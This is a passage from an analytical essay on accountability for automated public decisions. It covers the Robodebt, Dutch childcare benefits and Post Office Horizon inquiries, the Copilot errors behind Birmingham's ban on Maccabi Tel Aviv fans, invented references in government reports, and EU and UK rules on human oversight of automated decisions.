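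None of this is evidence that a shared AI model has already caused such a loss, but regulators would also struggle to see one. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the FSB described regulators' monitoring as at an early stage. The FSB said correlations between firms were particularly hard to track because data are scarce and firms disclose too little. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank is using scenarios and simulations, including tests of whether AI systems would "herd" by making the same trades at once. A simulation can show how herding might happen, but not whether the programs that banks actually use would herd.

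Lending errors are better suited to direct measurement. A regulator could send the same invented loan applications to many lenders and count how often all of them refused the same creditworthy applicant. A single bank could not learn this from its own files, which would show only that it had refused about as many people as usual.

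## Public inquiries into automated debts, fraud flags and accounts

A regulator that sends lenders invented applications could find a shared mistake early. In Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, mistakes in automated systems harmed thousands of people before anyone stopped them. Official inquiries later had to work out what had happened.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded repayments from people who had received benefits. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials treated parents as fraudsters over small errors in their paperwork. In Britain, an accounting system called Horizon wrongly showed money missing from Post Office branches, and some people who ran the branches went to prison. Robodebt applied a simple rule, the Dutch system included a statistical score, and Horizon kept accounts; none of these systems was a language model.

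| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Post Office Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system produced | Debts based on average income | Risk scores for applications | Accounts showing missing money |
| Who treated it as established | The benefits department | Tax officials, who treated suspicion as fraud | The Post Office and criminal courts |
| Who objected | Claimants, staff, lawyers, a tribunal | Parents, lawyers, the ombudsman | The people who ran the branches |
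| Which forum changed the outcome | The Federal Court, 2019 | Parliament and the highest administrative court, 2019–20 | The High Court, 2019 |
| Main consequences | Cancelled debts, two findings of corruption | The government's resignation, compensation | Quashed convictions, compensation, a police investigation |

### Robodebt

Officials at Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the Robodebt program in 2014 to recover money from people they suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figure covered a whole year. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported, a method known as income averaging.

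Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings for that period. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If an income of A$1,000 reduces the fortnightly benefit by A$400, the program calculates a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

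Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income during the Robodebt years, according to an analysis by Professor Whiteford described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

The department invited people to prove the average wrong and demanded repayment if they did not. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left long before. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people but cost the government a net A$565 million.

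The department had evidence against the method from the start. In 2014 its own analysis showed that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This figure does not measure the size or direction of the differences, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing. But after that analysis, no one should have treated an averaged figure as proof of a debt.

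In the same year, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. According to the version that ministers approved in March 2015, the way officials assessed income would not change.

Others objected once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisors in 2016 that the process could not find the information needed to investigate a debt properly, and she wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging on other people, so a claimant who won at the tribunal cleared only her own debt.

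The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had a better chance to stop the scheme. He asked Social Services for its legal advice in February 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. In Bovens's terms, the actor gave the forum a false answer to the right question. The Ombudsman's April report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, which made it harder to challenge.

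In November 2019, the government abandoned debts based only on averaging, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful and a claimant brought a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020, it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that depended on averaging.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. An inspector then found that the head of that commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy began a new investigation in April 2025.

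The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court.

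The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. One was Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why an earlier warning about the law had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought a minister in his position could rely on his department. His department's submission contained 51 proposals, and the ministers met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. They worked from summaries by the finance department and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals.

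Those ministers were in much the same position as the hardship committee with its one-page summary, except that officials had written theirs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance in advance to cover part of their childcare costs, and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, without knowing why the scores were high.

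In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The score only selected a family for examination. The worst financial harm came from how the tax administration recovered money. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered 90 percent, but a mother could prove that she had paid only €900 of her €1,000 share. A proportional rule would have paid 90 percent of the €9,900 she could account for and reclaimed €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the whole €9,000. If officials also decided she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they could refuse her an ordinary repayment plan.

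Parents who went to court faced the same rule, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A court hearing gives citizens little protection when the court correctly applies an unfair rule.

The tax administration also ignored objections from the national ombudsman and one of its own legal advisers. In 2017 the ombudsman criticised its treatment of one group of families, and the adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020.

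In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). *Ongekend onrecht* concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, the tax administration, the administrative courts and parliament, which had passed the legislation. The government resigned the following month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The ministers had resigned as a group, and their resignation did not settle what any one official should answer for.

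Much of the committee's criticism concerned a fraud team that stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The team assumed that most parents in each group were cheating. Officials made that assumption themselves, so the affair is weaker evidence against risk scores than it is reputed to be.

### Horizon and the Post Office

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Many paid out of their savings. The Post Office prosecuted others for theft or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing.

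The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that several senior Post Office staff knew the original version of Horizon could make errors. Some employees also knew of faults in the version that replaced it in 2010.

A change in the law made the accounts harder to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement impractical, and parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

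The presumption that a computer was working properly is convenient when nobody seriously doubts the computer. But a defendant in a dispute over Horizon needed evidence of a fault to rebut it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might contain that evidence. If they did not disclose known faults, the defendant had little else to rely on.

Software's general reliability is also poor evidence of what caused an unexplained loss. If, across 10,000 branches, software errors create five large false shortfalls each month and thefts cause five real ones, the software is free of such errors in 99.95 percent of branches that month, but half the shortfalls are false. A court that heard only the 99.95 percent figure would convict with far too much confidence.

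Subpostmasters had a similar problem in civil cases. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton to repay about £25,000 that Horizon showed as missing from his branch. He represented himself and blamed the software, but could not identify the fault. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and went bankrupt.

The outcome changed when 555 subpostmasters sued together and could afford lawyers and experts. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had withheld relevant material and in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing.

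The public inquiry heard 298 witnesses before its hearings ended in December 2024. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm to victims, and left blame for a later volume. Williams wrote that there was "a real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. In March 2026 the government began tracking its progress on the inquiry's recommendations through the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

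Compensation has been slow, though faster than punishment. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. A 2024 law had overturned 611 convictions. Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute but had paid nothing.

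By May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that without nearly twice as many investigators this could take up to five years longer, by which time some of the events will be more than thirty years old.

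### How much harm did automation do?

All three cases also support a different explanation, in which bad policy and law caused the harm, concealment prolonged it, and automation only increased the number of victims.

Robodebt offers the best test because the department used averaging with different amounts of automation. Staff ran a manual version from July 2015, a year before the online system, and the use of averaging rose dramatically even then. In 2017 the department added a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt, but the debts were still unlawful. Checking the division by 26 could not fix them, because the averaging rule should not have been applied in the first place. An override rate would not have revealed the problem either, because staff who followed the department's rule had no reason to record a disagreement.

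Automation changed how the department looked for evidence. Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually contacted the claimant and sought records from employers, and used averaging only as a last resort. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that the online system applied averaging to people who did not respond, without an officer first looking for that evidence. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the automation used at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

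The department didn't need to buy software to tell its staff to stop looking for payslips. But the proposed savings of about A$1 billion depended on some 867,000 checks, and only an online process made that many checks seem feasible. The scale that automation offered was therefore part of the reason for adopting the policy.

The rival explanation fits the Dutch affair better. The recovery rule would have been just as ruinous for families chosen at random. The model still affected which families officials examined, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory.

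It fits Horizon worst, because the software itself created false shortfalls. The Post Office's contracts, prosecutions and secrecy turned those errors into debts and prison sentences. But where a fault had caused the shortfall, the Post Office would have had nothing to prosecute if the accounts had been accurate.

The remedies differ for the same reason. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. These steps might have been enough for Robodebt, since anyone who saw the rule could have tested it on a person with irregular work. They would also have forced the department to defend its reasoning, a duty that Cofone says a public body cannot outsource. Publishing a rule would have helped subpostmasters much less, because they needed the fault records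 and a way to compare their transactions with Horizon's.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's legal reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the stronger structural causes of harm. The Australian record supports part of this concern, because the pressure for savings came before the software and does not depend on it.

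In Australia and the Netherlands, investigators could identify people who had received warnings and had the authority to act, which also counts against the idea that automation leaves nobody responsible. Proving what each person knew was harder. Justice Murphy, who heard the Robodebt class action, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred the explanation of a massive "stuff-up" to a conspiracy. The later corruption findings show that two officials deliberately misled others, but not that everyone involved took part in a cover-up.

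### Why inquiries cannot give a failure rate

Governments set up inquiries after failures have become notorious. Suppose public bodies use 3,000 automated systems, and three have led to inquiries. Those three could be the only systems that failed, a failure rate of 0.1 percent, or the only ones out of 300 failures that became public, a rate of 10 percent. The inquiry reports could look the same in either case.

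Whether a failure comes to light also depends on its victims. The subpostmasters shared an opponent and could organise, and the police investigation began after a television drama had angered the public. A model that wrongly refuses forty applicants in different towns may never attract the attention of a journalist, or of a judge who can demand emails. The best-known cases are therefore probably more harmful than the typical failure, and there are more failures than inquiries.

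The same selection makes it hard to identify causes. Officials ignored warnings in all three cases, but large public bodies receive many complaints, and some are mistaken. To test whether ignored warnings predict disaster, a researcher would also need to know how often officials ignored warnings about systems that worked well. Hindsight makes this harder, because an email that looks decisive in an inquiry report may have been one of hundreds that a manager received that week.

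Inquiries are more reliable on what happened within a case, but their evidence still has gaps. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied on emails and briefs because little direct evidence was available. Officials from the two departments had discussed the proposal in October 2014 in informal meetings without minutes. The two Australian commissions also disagreed about earlier practice. The Royal Commission found that staff had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually with the claimant's agreement, while the anti-corruption investigators heard evidence that staff had long used it as a last resort.

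Estimating how often automated systems fail requires a sample that wasn't chosen because of known failures. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. If such a body examined a random sample of systems, including those without complaints, and checked some of their decisions against the full files, it could estimate how many systems fail and how many of the people harmed never object.

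## Inquiries into official papers that contained AI-generated errors

A language model produces sentences rather than the figures that Robodebt, the Dutch risk model and Horizon produced, so its mistakes can enter an official paper and look like the work of the person who signed it. This happened in Birmingham, England, before a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The police advised against admitting Maccabi's supporters, and some of their evidence came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model.

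Two inquiries have reported on the ban. Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, gave its preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published their conclusions five weeks later in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

### From a search to a ban

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, whose members include council officials, councillors and police, advises on safety at the city's sports grounds. The council issues the safety certificate for a match, so it is ultimately responsible for the decision.

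The first known AI error came two months before the match. According to a letter to parliament from Craig Guildford (2026), then chief constable of West Midlands Police, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham that had never taken place. Guildford says the manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer planning the operation, and reported it on 17 September to the first meeting held by the gold commander, who had overall charge.

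The police also received real intelligence on 5 September. Elliott's *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa match was wrong* reports that it concerned possible trouble between away fans and local people, some of whom wanted to "arm" themselves. On 22 September, officers were still planning for Maccabi's fans to attend.

They changed their minds after a video call on 1 October with police commanders from Amsterdam, where there had been violence around a Maccabi match in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The British officer who took part made notes by hand, copied them into an email eight days later and threw the originals away.

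The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing. Two days later the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, because there had been "challenge" to the idea of excluding away fans. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several false or exaggerated claims about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised that Maccabi's fans should receive no tickets.

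The prime minister called this the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October. Its chair wanted a written report for what was to be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police supplied one, and the ban remained in place. The table compares some of the report's claims with Cooke's findings.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
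| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch police said they deployed 1,200 |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| Fans assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
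| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### Did Copilot cause the ban?

The invented West Ham match cannot explain the advisory group's first decision. Cooke's inspectors reviewed recordings of the meetings on 7 and 16 October, and the match first appeared in the group's papers in the written report of 24 October.

It could still have influenced the police, who had known about it for nearly six weeks, but they continued to plan for away fans after receiving it. The sentence Cooke quotes from the report also gives only the opponent, the competition and the date. If officers believed that Maccabi's fans had visited London without trouble, that would have been a reason to admit them.

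The false claims about Amsterdam matter more, because the police's view of events there was the "tipping point" in their decision to recommend a ban. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims came from a Copilot query. It also concluded that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October. The group's chair received that letter six days before the ban, so AI errors may have contributed to the first decision.

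It is hard to say how much they contributed. The MPs did not specify which claims came from Copilot, and outsiders cannot check evidence that remains confidential. Cooke had attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. He also found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, although he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when making their recommendation.

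The police also made mistakes that did not involve software. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had mentioned 5,000 officers during the call, but in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford described the figure as a "professional assumption". The police told the advisory group that local Jewish groups had raised concerns about the match, but the police had spoken only to the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews. Its representative had warned them that he did not speak for the local community.

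Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. Confirmation bias would explain why errors from different sources nearly all made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous, and why nobody caught them. It resembles the selective adherence that experimenters have observed in people given predictions about strangers.

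The ban might well have happened without Copilot. The police had real intelligence about local hostility and remembered serious disorder by fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw in 2023. Some councillors in the advisory group had campaigned against the match, and the MPs could not rule out political influence. Computing's headline, *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, therefore claims more than either inquiry established.

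### A request for reasons that made the evidence worse

The advisory group's chair twice asked the police for justification. The police responded first with the letter of 10 October and then with the report of 24 October, which had more errors than the letter. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it needed further justification afterwards. This gave the police a chance to "harden" their case until it included false claims.

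Officials who must defend a decision they have already made tend to look for support rather than for reasons to change it. A language model makes this easier because it can supply specific details in seconds to someone who doesn't want to doubt them. To find the real reasons for a decision, a forum should therefore ask what the officials knew when they made it, and keep that separate from anything they found later.

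Any member of the group could have looked up the West Ham match, and official Dutch accounts of the violence were available. But the police sent an unusually large number of senior officers to the meetings, and Cooke thought the officers had argued so emphatically that the other members had little choice but to agree. Unlike the groups in the chatroom experiments, who knew that the prediction they deferred to came from software, the Birmingham members deferred to the police and had no reason to suspect that software was involved. Warning them about automation bias would therefore not have helped.

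The police were in a better position to catch the errors. They had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through it. The officer responsible for intelligence on the operation did not help prepare the report.

Experts criticised the ban between the group's two decisions. After the public outcry, Guildford had asked the UK Football Policing Unit to review it. Elliott reports that the unit's reviewers considered a reduced number of away fans the "least worst" option, but also allowed for keeping the ban while talks with the government continued. In its written report three days later, the force still presented the fans as an exceptional danger.

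### How the answer came out

The correction began in the press in November, when The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognise some of the claims about Amsterdam. On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he told them, "We do not use AI", and said the mistake had come from a Google search.

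By then, someone had disclosed the use of Copilot within the force, but Guildford said he did not learn of it until 9 January. He wrote to the MPs on 12 January to correct his evidence. They accepted that he had not misled them intentionally but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because they had asked him specifically about AI five weeks before he repeated the denial.

In the Robodebt affair, an official knowingly misled the Ombudsman, but in this case the man who gave MPs false answers had apparently not been told the truth. Questioning the head of an organisation works only if staff tell the head about their mistakes. The inspectorate was more successful because it read about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, one of whom attributed the invented match to "an AI hallucination".

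The inspectors could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said on 1 October because the accounts differed and the original notes no longer existed. The Copilot result was easier to trace because the intelligence manager had emailed it to a colleague. Software errors can be easier to investigate than human misunderstandings if staff keep a record of what the software produced and who received it.

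### Who answered for the ban

The organisations involved disagreed about whose decision it was. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote that accountability lay with the advisory group and that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". The leader of Birmingham City Council described the police as the "key drivers" in the council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), though he accepted that the council also had work to do. Both descriptions are partly true, because the police recommended the ban and the group adopted the recommendation. This is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands, and it did not depend on AI.

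Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, held the chief constable, Guildford, ultimately responsible for the force's failures. On 14 January she told parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, but The Independent's *Home Secretary says she has no confidence in police boss after Maccabi fan ban* notes that she had no power to dismiss him. He retired soon afterwards and left with almost £60,000, according to the headline of Wood (2026), *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*.

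His temporary successor turned off Copilot throughout the force on his first day. *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* quotes him as saying he expected to use it again once the force had policies and guidelines in place. Turning it off removed one source of false information but did not address discarded notes or officers who failed to check a claim. Joyce (2026), the head of internal audit, identified poor record keeping as a common cause of weaknesses across the force in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*. She still concluded that the force's controls were generally working, though her team had not audited this operation.

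In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating three individuals for possible gross misconduct (Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff) and two other officers for possible misconduct (IOPC, 2026). The member of staff allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The announcement does not mean that any of the five will face disciplinary proceedings.

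The IOPC is investigating the senior people responsible for checking the report as well as the person who typed the query. If investigators had pursued only the latter, that person might have been in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a report that others wrote and approved. The IOPC's announcement says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. This is misleading because the first decision was taken eight days earlier, so the briefing could only have supported the group's choice to keep the ban.

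Changes to the advisory groups have been slower. In its April 2026 response to the Home Affairs Committee, the government committed to exploring stronger guidance for them. Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* reports that police inspectors later made 37 recommendations on event safety, including a threshold for referring risky events to a regional or national level. A referral could bring in people who had not already made up their minds, but they would still have to check the evidence.

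### Invented references in Australia and South Africa

The AI errors in Birmingham came from within a public body, but those in Australia came from a consultant. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including one attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in the Robodebt test case.

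Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department that commissioned the report said that its substance and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, it suggests that the invented sources never supported the recommendations. A reader who took the reference list as evidence of careful research would have been misled even if every recommendation was sensible.

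South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI in 2026 and withdrew it after journalists found that some of its references did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the references and nobody had verified them. The draft was open for public comment, so the error was found before the policy took effect. Withdrawing the draft was a stronger response than issuing a corrected edition, as Deloitte did, because it stopped the public from debating a text whose evidence they could not trust.

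Outsiders checked the references in both countries, although officials could have done it quickly. If one reference in ten is invented, someone who looks up 20 chosen at random from a long list has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. But checking that references exist catches only the most obvious kind of error. It would miss a real study that a language model has summarised wrongly, or a summary that leaves out an important fact, such as the employer's letter in the hardship case. Invented references are therefore probably overrepresented among the AI errors that become public.

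### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In the United States, officials used a language model to help choose which grants to end, rather than to write a paper. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025, and scholarly associations and authors sued. According to testimony in the case, a member of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. He told it to answer yes or no and explain in fewer than 120 characters.

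An explanation of that length has about twenty words, enough to name a feature of the project, such as its subject, but not to assess its merits. The question was not about merit either, so even a correct answer would have been a poor reason to tell a historian that her work no longer deserved support.

The recipients learned how ChatGPT was used because the lawsuit let their lawyers obtain documents and question officials under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government on free-speech grounds. Those grounds would apply equally if a person had sorted the grants by hand, since the government chose the criterion and ended the funding.

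## Rules that require a human decision-maker, and tests of whether they work

The scholars who lost their humanities grants won in court because the government's criterion violated free speech. Most people who receive a refusal can't make that argument. Lawmakers have tried to protect them by requiring a person to make the decision, or at least review it. These rules assume that the person will notice mistakes and can answer for the result. Some researchers have tested that assumption.

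### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

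The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a bank could refuse everyone below a certain score and have an employee confirm each refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

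The CJEU rejected that argument because it would have left nobody obliged to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The German court still had to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

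The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. The CJEU accepted the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. That finding has the same weakness as a low override rate, because a bank that studied every application carefully might also refuse nearly all of those people. A lender could show that the score was not decisive by producing applications it had decided for other reasons, but only if it had recorded those reasons.

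### What an explanation must contain

In the next case, a customer known as CK wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

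An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the formula, her own data and the value the company had assigned to each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that a company might instead say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

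In the hardship case, the city might tell the claimant that her score would have been 55 instead of 81 if her file had shown one employer in March. She would then see that the takeover had caused the problem. But the city would choose which change to mention, and could pick one that drew attention away from a more doubtful part of the model.

A company that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This partly solves the problem of the false explanation, because even if CK never receives the formula, the court or regulator can use it to check what the company told her.

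These rights apply to decisions that count as automated under Article 22. The claimant could not use them to learn how the score worked if the hardship committee read the file, argued about it and treated the score as one piece of evidence among many. French law covers this situation better. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) note in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that French authorities must tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and how it weighed them, even when an official made the final choice.

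### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include many systems for public benefits, hiring, credit and policing. *Article 14* of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to "remain aware" of.

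Making people aware of automation bias is a modest aim, and teaching students about it did little to help them in Skitka's flight simulator. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, the company that sold the hardship score could add an on-screen warning, but it could not give the caseworker more time for each claim.

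Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too, including monitoring the systems and providing competent oversight. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Kastanas and Pavlidis argue that oversight must be more than formal or symbolic, and that the overseer needs enough documentation and support to challenge the system's result.

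The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could be especially harmful. Two people who know what the software concluded may still make the same mistake, as the copying committee did in the worked example.

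Nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works, because the European Union postponed it in July 2026. The high-risk duties had been due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
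| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as the system's design stayed the same. The amendment also reworded the duty to train staff, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

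### British and American approaches

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It permits most automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person.

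The British test concerns what the human did, whereas the SCHUFA judgment concerns how much the score mattered. A committee that reads every file carefully should pass the British test even if it nearly always agrees with the software. The committee that spent four minutes on a summary is a harder case, because its members were free to refuse the advice but had not looked at the document that would have given them a reason to.

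British financial regulation makes named managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, firms must record what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration, because he had not done enough to make sure the bank managed the risks of relying on its supplier.

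That case concerned an IT project, but a bank that buys a credit model depends on its supplier in the same way. The regime resembles Thompson's proposal to make named people responsible for an organisation's design. Under the regime, a regulator does not have to search for the responsible person after a failure. A borrower who is refused a loan gains less, because the manager answers to the regulator and does not have to explain the decision to her.

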